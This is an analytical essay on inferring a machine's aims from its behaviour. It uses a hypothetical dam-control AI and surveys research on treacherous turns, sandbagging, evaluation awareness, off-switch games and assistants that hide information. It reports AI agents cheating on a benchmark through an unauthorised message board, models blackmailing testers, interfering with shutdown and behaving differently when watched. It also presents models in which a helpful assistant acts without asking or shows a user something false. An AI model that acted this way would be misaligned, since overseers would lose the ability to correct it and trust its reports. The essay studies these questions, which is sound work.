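Nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but engineers can get much closer to a complete record of a neural network. They can record its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its internal activity, and its inputs and outputs. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) therefore proposes a computational version of Lewis's problem, which is to work out a system's "propositional attitudes" from these facts and the relevant facts about its environment. Propositional attitudes are states such as believing that something is so, wanting it to be so, or giving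 it some probability.

Chalmers argues that identifying a system's active concepts is not enough to interpret it. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Identifying the whole proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake might believe one has happened or have one as its goal. Chalmers uses these terms in a broad sense, in which even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal, to avoid the dispute about whether machines have minds.

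The long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. The sample log, for a chess program, records the goal of winning, a judgement with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A log like this would distinguish the two dam machines by showing whether the machine gave a dam failure a probability of 0.05 or 0.005. Chalmers also suggests "reason logging", which would link each attitude to those that led to it. At the dam, it could show whether the machine wanted a low reservoir for its own sake or as a means to something else.

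No such system exists, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. A log would have to leave almost everything out, because an AI that believes "the dam is sound" arguably also believes "the dam is sound or the moon is made of cheese", and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only active or especially significant attitudes, or searching for those that meet a given criterion. But people who know less than the AI may not know what to search for. Some of its attitudes might also have no expression in any human language and require new notation.

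There is also no complete theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. In some theories this depends on what the state correlates with, and in others on how the system uses it. On many views the surroundings matter too, so the same program connected to a different dam would have beliefs about that dam. Current techniques for reading internal states are better at finding beliefs than goals. Some also need training examples for which people already know the truth, and these are hard to provide when only the machine knows the state of the embankment. Chalmers accepts that a sophisticated AI might find ways to evade the log.

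Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that researchers should start with behaviour in many different settings, because internal measurements can't yet rule out important alternatives. Their best example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. Accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. Both can affect what a system does, so researchers may not be able to tell them apart with a probe, a small program trained to detect a given kind of information in a network's activity.

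The distinction matters at the dam because a cautious machine might act as if the dam will fail without believing that it will. To test for the belief, the river authority could simulate the same embankment above an empty valley and see whether the machine still treated the dam as failing. The authority would need to watch something other than the gate that depends on the same belief, such as how urgently the machine schedules repairs. With no town to protect, even a machine that was certain of a collapse could leave the gate shut.

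Friedman and Duede borrow their approach from neuroscience. Researchers studying weakly electric fish had applied signals across the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that prey produce much more local signals, and this led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede think that researchers who look inside a system should use its observed behaviour to decide what to look for. This seems right, but researchers still can't infer what a machine wants from varied behaviour without some assumption about how it chooses. Friedman and Duede also acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being watched.

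The evidence that language models have goals is weaker than the evidence that they represent facts. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that these models meet key conditions for having internal representations, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether they have stable dispositions to act.

Sometimes no combination of beliefs and desires correctly explains what a machine does. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) compare the odd behaviour of language models with practices in unfamiliar cultures that look irrational to social scientists but may turn out to make sense. They recommend a pragmatic approach that uses several kinds of explanation, and argue that it can also help to identify behaviour that is better explained in non-rational terms. If a wiring fault had opened the spillway, for example, looking for the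 machine's reason would be a waste of time.

### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

An onlooker can interpret a machine without first working out what it believes. They can assume that the machine is good at getting what it wants, and look at what it gets.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, explains the idea with chess. An amateur who watches a grandmaster play a beginner can't predict the grandmaster's every move. If she could, she would be able to play just as well herself. But she can be very confident that the grandmaster will win. Yudkowsky calls this "Vingean uncertainty", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. As a player gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of the individual moves and more sure of the result.

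An interpreter can also infer aims from results. Someone who knows how chess pieces move but not the object of the game might think a strong player foolish for giving away a queen. After watching fifty of the player's games end with the opponent's king trapped, she can infer that trapping the king was the aim, even if she never understands why the player gave up the queen. This is an attractive way to interpret a better-informed machine, because the interpreter doesn't need to know what the machine knows.

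A made-up example shows how strong such evidence could be. Suppose a machine that aims to protect the town keeps it dry in 90% of wet years, while a machine with some unrelated aim does so in 30%. Each wet year in which the town stays dry multiplies the odds of the protective aim by three. Five such years, if independent, multiply the odds by 243.

But this inference depends on the machine being competent, and current systems still make elementary mistakes. If a stuck gauge makes the machine flood the same farm every August, an observer who assumes competence will conclude that it meant to. Some results are also by-products, just as a grandmaster usually loses some pawns while winning without wanting to lose them. So even if the machine is competent, the ruined crop shows at most that it thought releasing the water was worth the damage.

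### Different aims, the same early results

Results are a limited guide to an agent's aims, mainly because very different aims can require the same first steps. A chess player who needs to win and one who would be happy with a draw will both usually move their king to safety early. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this "instrumental convergence" in intelligent agents. He argues that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because those are useful for a wide range of final goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro's list of such goals includes staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving oneself and acquiring resources.

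Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, suggested that a machine built to prove the Riemann hypothesis might take over the world's computers to get enough computing power. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible might do the same. An observer who saw only the takeover couldn't tell which of the two goals the machine had.

More observation may not help. A machine that wants to sell as much hydroelectric power as possible also needs the dam to stay standing. If it keeps the town dry in 90% of wet years, just as a machine that aims to protect the town would, each wet year in which the town stays dry leaves the odds between the two aims unchanged. After a century of good results, the observer would know no more about which aim the machine has than she did at the start.

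When OpenAI tested AI agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, some of the tasks were accidentally impossible to solve legitimately. More than 1,200 agents set up an unauthorised message board and used it to coordinate cheating. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident in August 2026. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, later said that the agents had worked hard to get better internet infrastructure, often reasoning that this general capability might help the group. The investigators could read that reasoning, but someone who saw only the effort to get better connections could not have told whether the agents wanted to pass a test or steal data.

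Convergence also has limits. A goal that is easy to satisfy, such as reaching a particular water level by the end of the month, gives a machine much less reason to gather resources. Agents with different final goals start to behave differently once they switch from collecting resources to using them, but by then they may be much harder to stop.

### Testing who knows more

Before relying on a machine's competence, a river authority would want evidence that the machine knows more than the engineers. The authority can't see what would have happened if it had followed the engineers' advice instead, but it can sometimes still tell whether the machine knows more by using a scoring rule of the kind Babichenko studies.

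In each round of the model, the decision-maker chooses one of n options and the adviser recommends one. An outsider sees the choice, the advice and the result of the chosen option, which is always a positive number. A scoring test gives each round a score based on what the outsider sees, then averages the scores over time. The test selects the decision-maker if the average is positive, the adviser if it is negative, and whichever of the two was set as the default in advance if it is zero.

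In the test for which party is better informed when both choose at the same time, the decision-maker gains the value of the result if the choice matches the advice, and loses that value divided by n − 1 if it doesn't. Ties go to the decision-maker.

Suppose the machine makes the decisions and the engineers advise. Each day, one of two gate settings is worth 3 and the other is worth 1, and which one is better changes unpredictably.

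- If only the machine knows which setting is better, it can choose that setting on a quarter of the days. When the engineers recommend the better setting, its expected score is ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0. When they recommend the worse one, it is −¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1 = 0. The machine wins the tie.
- If only the engineers know, the machine can do no better than choose at random. The engineers can then recommend the worse setting every day, which gives an expected score of −½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = −1. The engineers win.

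The test identifies the right party, but it rewards terrible decisions. The well-informed machine uses the better setting only one day in four, producing an average value of 1.5 instead of a possible 3. If the settings were worth 99 and 1, it would use the better one only one day in a hundred and produce 2% of the possible value. A better scoring rule can't fully solve this problem. With two options, no rule that identifies the better-informed party can guarantee more than half of the best achievable welfare, which is no more than tossing a coin guarantees.

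When one party reacts to the other, scoring doesn't work in general, even if the same problem repeats every day. There is an exception when the choice is between a safe option and a risky one and the adviser speaks first, but the test for that case rewards alarming behaviour. At the dam, opening the spillway is the safe option because the loss is known, and keeping it shut is the risky one. The machine gets no points for opening the spillway. If it keeps the spillway shut, it gets more points the worse the engineers' advice turns out to be. Suppose the engineers say to keep it shut, and only the machine knows that the dam will fail if it stays shut. If the machine cares only about winning the test, it will follow their advice and let the dam fail, because that proves them wrong.

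These results about scoring tests assume that one party is better informed in Blackwell's sense, and that the extra information is worth at least some fixed amount in every round. They also assume that both parties care only about being selected, so a machine that preferred to hide its knowledge would defeat the test. The outsider sees each result immediately but doesn't know what information either party has. Changing the set-up changes what the outsider can learn:

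| Set-up | Can an outsider identify the better-informed party? |
|---|---|
| Both choose simultaneously and want only to be selected | Yes, with a scoring test |
| One reacts to the other | Not with a scoring test, in general |
| One option has a known result, and the adviser speaks first | Yes, with a scoring test |
| One option has a known result, and the decision-maker goes first | Not with a scoring test |
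| Both simply choose or recommend what they think is best | Not in general, because the same record can arise whichever one knows more |
| Both also forecast the result of the chosen option | Yes, by comparing the errors in their forecasts |
| They take turns as decision-maker | Yes, by comparing their results |

Two honest parties can be harder to tell apart than two who are trying to win, because when both do what they think is best, they may never produce the observations that would distinguish them.

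Babichenko also shows that a more flexible test can avoid most of the damage when both parties choose simultaneously. The outsider scores only increasingly rare rounds (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), and good results in the other rounds slightly raise the decision-maker's chance of being selected. In the long run this does not reduce welfare, and the outsider can make the chance of selecting the wrong party as small as it likes, though not zero.

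For a river authority, forecasts are probably the most practical option. Before each gate movement, the machine and the engineers would each record the water levels and embankment pressures they expected to follow, and the authority would later compare the squared errors. If the machine's errors were consistently smaller, the onlooker who was sure that the dam was sound would have good reason to doubt herself before calling the machine callous.

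## Why harmful-looking and kind-looking acts can be weak evidence of priorities

Suppose the dam machine has made better forecasts than the engineers for a year. The onlooker now has good reason to think it knows more about the dam than she does, but she still can't tell whether it cares about the farm. When it opens the spillway again, how much should that count against it?

An act supports one account of the machine's priorities over another only if the act is more likely under that account. By Bayes' theorem, an observer multiplies her starting odds between the two accounts by the ratio of the act's probabilities under each. A ratio of 20 is strong evidence. If the ratio is 1, the act favors neither account, however shocking or touching it is.

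### How much one flood should count

The onlooker is 90% confident (odds of 9 to 1) that the machine is careful, meaning that it cares about the farm and the town, rather than indifferent, meaning that it only wants to hit a target water level. She thinks an indifferent machine would flood the farm in 20 dry months out of 1,000, and a careful one in only 1, because she can think of hardly any good reason to do it. A flood is therefore 20 times as likely if the machine is indifferent, so when she sees one, the odds become 9 to 20 and her confidence that the machine is careful drops to 31%.

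Now suppose that dams like this one develop dangerous hidden leaks in 10 of every 1,000 dry months, and that a careful machine would detect every leak and open the spillway. The ratio is then only 2, the odds become 9 to 2, and her confidence drops to 82%. Her confidence changes even though the flood is the same, because it depends on how often there are good reasons she can't see, and she is badly placed to estimate that.

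She can improve the estimate by having engineers survey the embankment with a method that finds nine leaks in ten. If they find nothing, a hidden leak becomes a much less likely explanation. If the machine is careful, it would flood the farm and the survey would find no leak in only 1 month out of 1,000, so the ratio goes back to about 20 and her confidence to about 31%.

### Would we see the reason if there were one?

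Philosophers of religion have argued about a similar problem for decades. In 1979 William Rowe published an argument against the existence of God, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* sets out roughly like this:

1. If God exists, God permits an evil only if permitting it is necessary to secure some greater good or prevent some worse evil.
2. At least one evil is not necessary for anything of the kind.
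3. Therefore, God does not exist.

Rowe supported the second premise with the example of a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire. He argued that people can't find any good that required the fawn's suffering, however hard they think, so there probably isn't one.

Sceptical theists reject that last step because they think humans know too little to conclude that an apparently pointless evil has no justifying reason. An atheist can agree, since the claim is about what people can know. Stephen Wykstra, who revived the idea in 1984, proposed a test called CORNEA, the "Condition On ReasoNable Epistemic Access". Under this test, failing to see a reason is grounds for thinking there is none only if we would probably have seen it had it been there. A doctor who drops a needle, looks it over and declares it free of germs fails the test, because the needle would look the same with germs on it. Wykstra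 thinks we would likewise probably fail to see God's reasons, much as a baby fails to understand its parents' plans.

Michael Bergmann reached a similar conclusion by arguing that we have no good reason to think the possible goods we know of are representative of all possible goods. He says the same about possible evils, and about the ways in which goods depend on permitting evils. Similarly, a gardener who has only grown habaneros shouldn't generalise about all hot peppers. On Bergmann's view, our sample may be representative, but we can't assume that it is.

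Critics object that Wykstra's test would rule out ordinary learning from experience. If a child has napped at day care every day for three months, a parent can reasonably infer that he is napping today. But the three-month record would be the same if he were awake today. In *Foundations of skeptical theism*, Wykstra and Perrine defend the test against this kind of counterexample. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they read the test as requiring that the evidence have a probability below 0.5 if the belief is false. Philosophers still dispute whether this defense works, but it makes the test closely related to the likelihood ratio.

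The test gives different results for different acts at the dam. Engineers walking along the embankment wouldn't notice an internal leak, so their noticing nothing is weak evidence that there isn't one. Finding nothing in a good survey is much stronger evidence. If the machine never telephoned the farmer, it is hard to think of a hidden fact about the dam that would have made a call harmful. Rowe argued similarly that a loving God would at least offer an explanation or comfort. Sceptical theists answer that God's silence might also serve some good beyond our understanding. That is much harder to believe about a machine that could have phoned, because we know roughly what a phone call requires and does.

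Repeated harms also count differently against theism and against the machine. Perrine and Wykstra argue that each new unexplained evil doesn't keep lowering the probability of theism, because the early cases rule out only the versions on which God usually explains himself, and unexplained evils are already expected on the rest. With dams, people have independent evidence about how often embankments leak, so a river authority shouldn't let a defender of the machine raise the assumed rate of hidden leaks after each flood. If the likelihood ratio is 2 for each flood and the floods are independent, three floods reduce odds of 9 to 1 in the machine's favor to 9 to 8.

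Even if sceptical theism succeeds, it only stops a harmful-looking act from counting against God. It gives no reason to believe that God is good, and theists get their reasons for that from elsewhere. Readers of Isaac Asimov's story about the Machines, computers whose small harms serve humanity, can learn from the story that the Machines mean well, but a river authority interpreting an artificial mind has no such source.

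### Hidden reasons and moral paralysis

Taking hidden reasons seriously can also make it hard to act. Suppose someone in the woods finds a small child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. Obviously they should help. But if they think that, for all anyone knows, the suffering is necessary for a greater good, it is unclear why they should interfere. The philosopher Scott Sehon concludes that a theist who took this possibility seriously would suffer "moral paralysis". An engineer who reasoned the same way would never use the manual override to close the gate.

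Some theists reply that God has commanded us to prevent suffering, although critics doubt that a sceptical theist can know what God commands. Others say that the good may depend on God permitting the evil, rather than on the evil itself. A mother might let her son skip his homework and get a terrible mark, because he can only become responsible if the choice is his. The bad mark does no good in itself, so it wouldn't be wrong for somebody else to help him avoid it. A third group accepts that nobody knows the overall value of an act, since nobody knows all its consequences, and finds this acceptable.

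The river authority can make the engineer's decision easier by telling her to act on what she is able to find out. This can be a good rule even if the machine sometimes turns out to have been right, and it lets her close the gate without first deciding what the machine cares about.

If we accept that the machine may have unknowable good reasons to flood a farm, we should also accept that it may have such reasons to lie. Critics make this argument against theists who rely on revelation. The machine's own assurance that it had a good reason for the flood therefore isn't enough to settle whether it had one.

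### The treacherous turn

Conversely, kind-looking acts may hide unfriendly goals. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considers a plan to test an advanced AI repeatedly in a closed, simulated environment and release it only if it behaves well. He argues that a sufficiently intelligent unfriendly AI would realise that its release depended on good behaviour, and would behave well until it was too strong for anyone to stop. He calls the change that follows the "treacherous turn". He adds that such an AI might fail hard tests on purpose to hide how capable it is, or even let people terminate it if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals.

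To see how much good behaviour proves, compare the careful machine with two others. A careless machine does the kind thing 70% of the time, independently on each occasion. A waiting machine has hostile aims but does the kind thing every time until it is strong enough to act on them. Suppose the onlooker watches one of these machines on 20 occasions and sees 20 kind acts.

| Machine | Her belief beforehand | Chance of each kind act | Her belief after 20 kind acts |
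|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Careless | 39% | 70% | 0.05% |
| Waiting | 1% | 100% | 1.6% |

The kind acts are strong evidence against carelessness. But they leave the odds of a careful machine to a waiting one at 60 to 1, just as a century of dry years couldn't distinguish a protective machine from one that sells power. If she thought the waiting machine was likely to begin with, good behaviour would not reassure her.

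Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, points out how closely Bostrom's reply resembles sceptical theism. In both cases, somebody blocks an inference from how things seem to how they are, by appealing to our limits and to the powers of the mind we are trying to judge. Danaher notes three differences:

- God is supposed to be maximally intelligent and powerful, while a superintelligent AI would only be much more so than we are.
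- God is supposed to have created the whole universe, so everything in it is some evidence of what God is like. An AI is responsible for only a small part of the world.
- Sceptical theists block an inference from apparent evil, while Bostrom blocks one from apparent kindness.

Danaher thinks the analogy survives all three differences. I think the last one matters more in the dam case than this suggests, because the two inferences have to be checked in different ways. To excuse a harmful act, the machine's defenders need a fact about the world, such as a leak, which engineers can look for. Critics can explain away a kind act just by supposing that the machine wants people to trust it, and engineers can't check that by inspecting the dam.

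### Absurd, or a reason for much more caution?

Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from the analogy and doesn't choose between them.

One response is a reductio that says Bostrom's treacherous turn argument leads to absurd beliefs, so we should drop or revise it. If an AI can hide its intelligence, perhaps a dangerous one already exists. Danaher's examples in 2015 were Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson, a program that had won a quiz show, either of which might have been hiding its intelligence. We successfully rely on past performance in engineering, and it seems absurd to stop. Danaher also compares Bostrom's argument with David Hume's point that past sunrises can't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume may be right, but we all still rely on past experience.

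The comparison with Hume is weak because an agent that wants to be released gains by passing its tests, while the sun gains nothing by rising when we watch. We already make allowances for this with people, such as new employees on probation. The reductio is right, though, that the possibility that a machine is waiting doesn't make it likely. Nobody had evidence that Watson could recognise a test, let alone plan around one, so a sensible onlooker would have started with a tiny probability that it was waiting and left it there.

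Danaher also concludes that if Bostrom is right, we should be far more worried than even Bostrom seems to be. We have little idea what a superintelligence could think of, so perhaps we should shut down all AI projects and hope that none has already made the treacherous turn. This worry is greater because tests in a box reveal much less about an AI than the whole universe would reveal about its creator. Short-term benefits wouldn't show that an AI is safe either, because they might be part of a plan that harms us later.

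If this argument rests on ignorance alone, it also counts against shutting everything down, which could lead to a disaster we can't foresee. We would be as paralysed as the walker in the woods. The case for caution has to rest on the stakes. Suppose the valley would gain 1 by handing the gates to a careful machine and lose 100 by handing them to a waiting machine. With the probabilities in the table, the expected gain is about 0.98 and the expected loss about 1.64, so the authority should keep control even if it is 98% confident that the machine is careful. But if the waiting account starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, so the decision depends heavily on where that starting figure comes from.

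### Can anything count against the suspicion?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that they treat bad behaviour as evidence that an AI is dangerous and good behaviour as evidence that it may be hiding its aims, so nothing could show that it is safe. The paper calls the book's method "more theology than science". It says that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be trying to poison everyone, but that is implausible without specific evidence.

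A kind colleague might bring cookies to the office, but a poisoner would too, so the cookies hardly help us tell which one we are dealing with. We eat them because we know from long experience that very few colleagues are poisoners. We have no comparable experience with a new kind of machine from which to estimate a starting probability that it means harm.

Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory of the danger that makes testable predictions about earlier systems; they don't need to see an unfriendly superintelligence first. Yudkowsky and Soares cite real cases as signs of "alien drives", including models that blackmailed people in tests or cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is distinctly human, and rare. Neither side has said in advance how often its theory predicts blackmail, so the cases are poor evidence for either. One commenter on the essay replied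 that some dangers may not show up until models are very capable, and that people dismiss the demonstrations as artificial. The first point is reasonable, but it can't excuse a lack of evidence indefinitely.

Evidence could contradict parts of the treacherous-turn story. Models might be unable to tell a test from real use, or might recognise tests and behave the same way regardless. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues checked the first possibility by having models judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

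In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI models not to break rules secretly or underperform on purpose. The rate of such acts in the model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often reasoned in writing that somebody was testing them. Covert acts became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

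These results don't show that the models have hostile plans. Drivers also slow down when they see a police car, and very few of them have hostile plans. But good behaviour in a test that a model recognises is weaker evidence than it would have been for Watson. Santos-Grueiro warned that behaviour may depend on being observed, and researchers have measured this effect.

Bad behaviour in tests is hard to interpret too. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Schlatter and colleagues in which some leading models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. A machine that was hiding its aims would presumably not do this in front of its testers, and the unfinished task is a simpler explanation than a wish to survive. In the paper's own experiment, a small model has to choose between KEEP and STOP in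 invented shutdown scenarios, and the paper cautions that choosing KEEP doesn't show that the model is motivated by self-preservation.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that AI will pass through intermediate stages, when it is strong enough to cause trouble but too weak to take over, and that people can fix the problems they see then. The 2025 models fit this fairly well, since they noticed they were being tested and wrote this where researchers could read it. Even Bostrom allows for a brief moment when an AI has thought of deceiving people but hasn't yet hidden the thought. People can use such a stage to develop more realistic tests and ways of reading a model's internal states, but it may not last.

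### When a helpful machine lets people switch it off

Game theorists have studied when a machine that wants exactly what its user wants would still resist shutdown, which looks like about the worst thing it could do.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants to maximise value for a human but isn't sure what she values. When considering an action, the robot has three options. It can act at once, bypassing her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

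Suppose the robot thinks there is a 75% chance that the action is worth 4 to her and a 25% chance that it is worth −8. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 1. If the robot waits, and she knows which case is true, she will allow the action when it is worth 4 and stop it when it is worth −8. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.75 × 4 = 3, so the robot expects to gain 2 by leaving its off switch alone.

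Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the human is rational, the robot never does better by disabling the switch, and it does strictly better by waiting whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. The switch is useful to the robot because it learns something about what she wants from her decision. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the robot would learn nothing and gain nothing by waiting.

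The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone shrinks as it becomes surer of her preferences. If it is completely certain, it has reason to wait for her decision only if she always decides correctly. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, get a similar result with a machine that learns a person's tastes from her choices, such as between risotto recipes. The machine has reason to leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

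But the human in the original game knows everything relevant that the robot knows. The engineers at the dam don't.

### When a helpful machine has reason not to wait

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption by letting each side see only part of the situation. The two sides still share the same payoff, and the human is still perfectly rational.

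In their File Deletion Game, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains some code, which is equally likely to be legacy code (written for 1.0) or modern code (written for 2.0), and only the assistant knows which. Both receive the payoff in this table if the code runs and 0 if it doesn't.

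| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes version 1.0. Legacy code on version 2.0 does little harm, but it doesn't delete the files.

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. The user can't see which type it is. If she has version 1.0, the code is worth (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 on average, so she refuses and they get 0. If she has version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2 on average, so she agrees. The two versions are equally likely, so always asking is worth (0 + 2) / 2 = 1 on average.

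They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The four equally likely cases now give:

- version 1.0 with legacy code: the assistant runs it, +3
- version 2.0 with legacy code: the assistant runs it, −1
- version 1.0 with modern code: the user refuses, 0
- version 2.0 with modern code: the user agrees, +5

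The average is 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well. So half the time, an assistant that wants exactly what the user wants acts without asking her. When she has version 2.0 and the legacy code fails, she sees that the assistant didn't ask and got it wrong. She might well call it careless, although it was following the best available policy.

One might hope to fix this by giving the user more information. Garber and colleagues show that this can backfire. In a second version of the game there are three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code:

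| User's version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the best assistant always asks before running code. She refuses when she sees a 1 and agrees when she sees a 2, for an average of 1. If she can see the whole number, the best assistant runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. When asked, she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 1.1 and 2.0, for an average of 4/3. Always asking would give only 7/6.

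This happens because the user also learns from whether the assistant asks. If it asks only about code B, she can infer from a question that the code is B. That information was of little use when she could see only the first digit, because she couldn't tell 1.0, where code B does great damage, from 1.1, where it works well. Once she can tell them apart, the information becomes useful, and the assistant can give it to her only by not asking about code A.

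Limited communication can also make the assistant ask less often. A few extra messages allow new combinations of messages and questions, and the best combination may involve asking less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which a single extra message changes the assistant from always asking to almost never asking. Giving the assistant less information can have the same effect. More information or communication never lowers what the human and assistant can achieve with their best strategies, but it doesn't reliably make the assistant more deferential.

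Full communication does help. If the assistant can tell the user everything it has seen, it can always leave the decision to her without losing anything. In the original File Deletion Game, she would run the code only when it matched her system, for an average payoff of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. But if the assistant already knows everything the user knows, and so is better informed in Blackwell's sense, it loses nothing by never asking her, which is uncomfortable for anyone who has to supervise such a machine.

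A helpful machine may also fail to give a warning. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the bracket is giving way. The operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of danger. To her, a safe grasp is worth 430 and a dangerous one −840, so on average the grasp is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and she would let it go ahead. If she doesn't treat a question from the robot as a warning, she will approve the grasp even when the robot asks. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack will probably fall into the aisle. If both treated a question as a sign of danger, she would stop the grasp.

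The robot in this model can only go ahead or ask. A real robot could presumably leave the shelf alone, and if it didn't, that would be a better reason to doubt its priorities than its failure to ask.

### When a helpful machine hides things

A machine that conceals information from its user also looks guilty. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why a machine with the user's own goals might do it.

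An act that looks harmful may be the machine's best way to pass on information that only it has. In one example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, and it can't send her a message. Its best policy is to delete the incompatible versions from the list, so that she picks one that works.

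The assistant may want to learn what she prefers. Suppose she has to choose between two computers that are both built for ordinary processing. The assistant could make one look like a graphics machine, see which she picks, and use the answer when it later has to choose for her. This example is much less comfortable because the assistant deliberately shows her something false.

An assistant may also give a user less information because she may make mistakes. For example, a user has to choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual lists the exact value of each setting, while a short summary shows only which is better. In the model, she makes more mistakes when the difference looks small. She averages about 3.86 with the manual and about 3.93 with the summary, so the assistant gives her the summary.

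Emmons and colleagues call this "interference" rather than "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. If she knows that it deletes incompatible versions, she learns more from the shortened list than she would from the full one. But someone trying to work out a machine's priorities usually doesn't know its policy. If the dam machine removes a pressure reading from the engineers' screen, they see the same gap whether it has found that the sensor is faulty or is hiding the evidence of a mistake.

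Emmons and colleagues prove that a machine with no private information never needs to hide anything if the user plays her best strategy. In their experiments, the machine's incentive to hide things grew as it had more private information. If the machine can communicate with the user without restriction, it no longer needs to hide things in order to inform her, though Emmons and colleagues doubt that the two would always understand each other in practice.

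### Why none of this is a reason to trust a machine that resists

All the models of helpful machines assume that human and machine share the same payoff, so they start with a machine that has good priorities and work out what it would do. A river authority has to reason in the other direction, from what the machine did to whether its priorities are good. The authority can learn from the models that a helpful machine would sometimes resist, but not how many of the machines that resist are helpful.

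In the File Deletion Game, a helpful assistant runs the code without asking half the time, while an assistant that simply wants its code to run does so every time. Seeing that the assistant didn't ask therefore doubles the odds that it is selfish rather than helpful. If the user was 90% confident that it was helpful, she should now be 82% confident, a much smaller drop than she might have expected.

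Garber and colleagues' game also makes other generous assumptions. The human is rational, asking her doesn't reduce the payoff, both sides understand the rules, and they play only once. The results describe the best possible strategies, which real systems may not find. Garber and colleagues also leave open whether their examples resemble common situations. They point out that even a shared payoff may not capture everything the human cares about, so a machine that avoids shutdown to maximise it could still do something she would hate.

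A designer can therefore reasonably insist that the machine always ask. In the File Deletion Game, this lowers the average payoff by 3/4 if the assistant is helpful, but the user keeps the power to refuse if it isn't. It is better for the assistant to tell her everything it knows, which raises the average payoff to 2 and lets her make every decision. This works only if she can understand what it tells her and has some reason to believe it.

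## Why asking the machine and rewarding its answers may fail

An engineer at the river authority could ask the machine, "Why did you open the spillway?", and it might reply that it expected the dam to fail. The machine loses nothing by saying this, and the engineer can't check whether it's true. Economists call messages like this "cheap talk", and they have worked out how much a listener can learn from them when the speaker knows more and has slightly different goals.

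### How much a biased adviser reveals

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study a better-informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. To apply their model to the dam, suppose the right gate opening on a given day is a number t between 0 (shut) and 1 (fully open), with every value equally likely. Only the machine knows t. It sends a message, and the engineers choose an opening a. Their loss is (a − t)², so they want a to equal t. The machine's loss is (a − t − b)², so it wants the gate open by b more than they do. Both sides know b, which measures the difference in their priorities.

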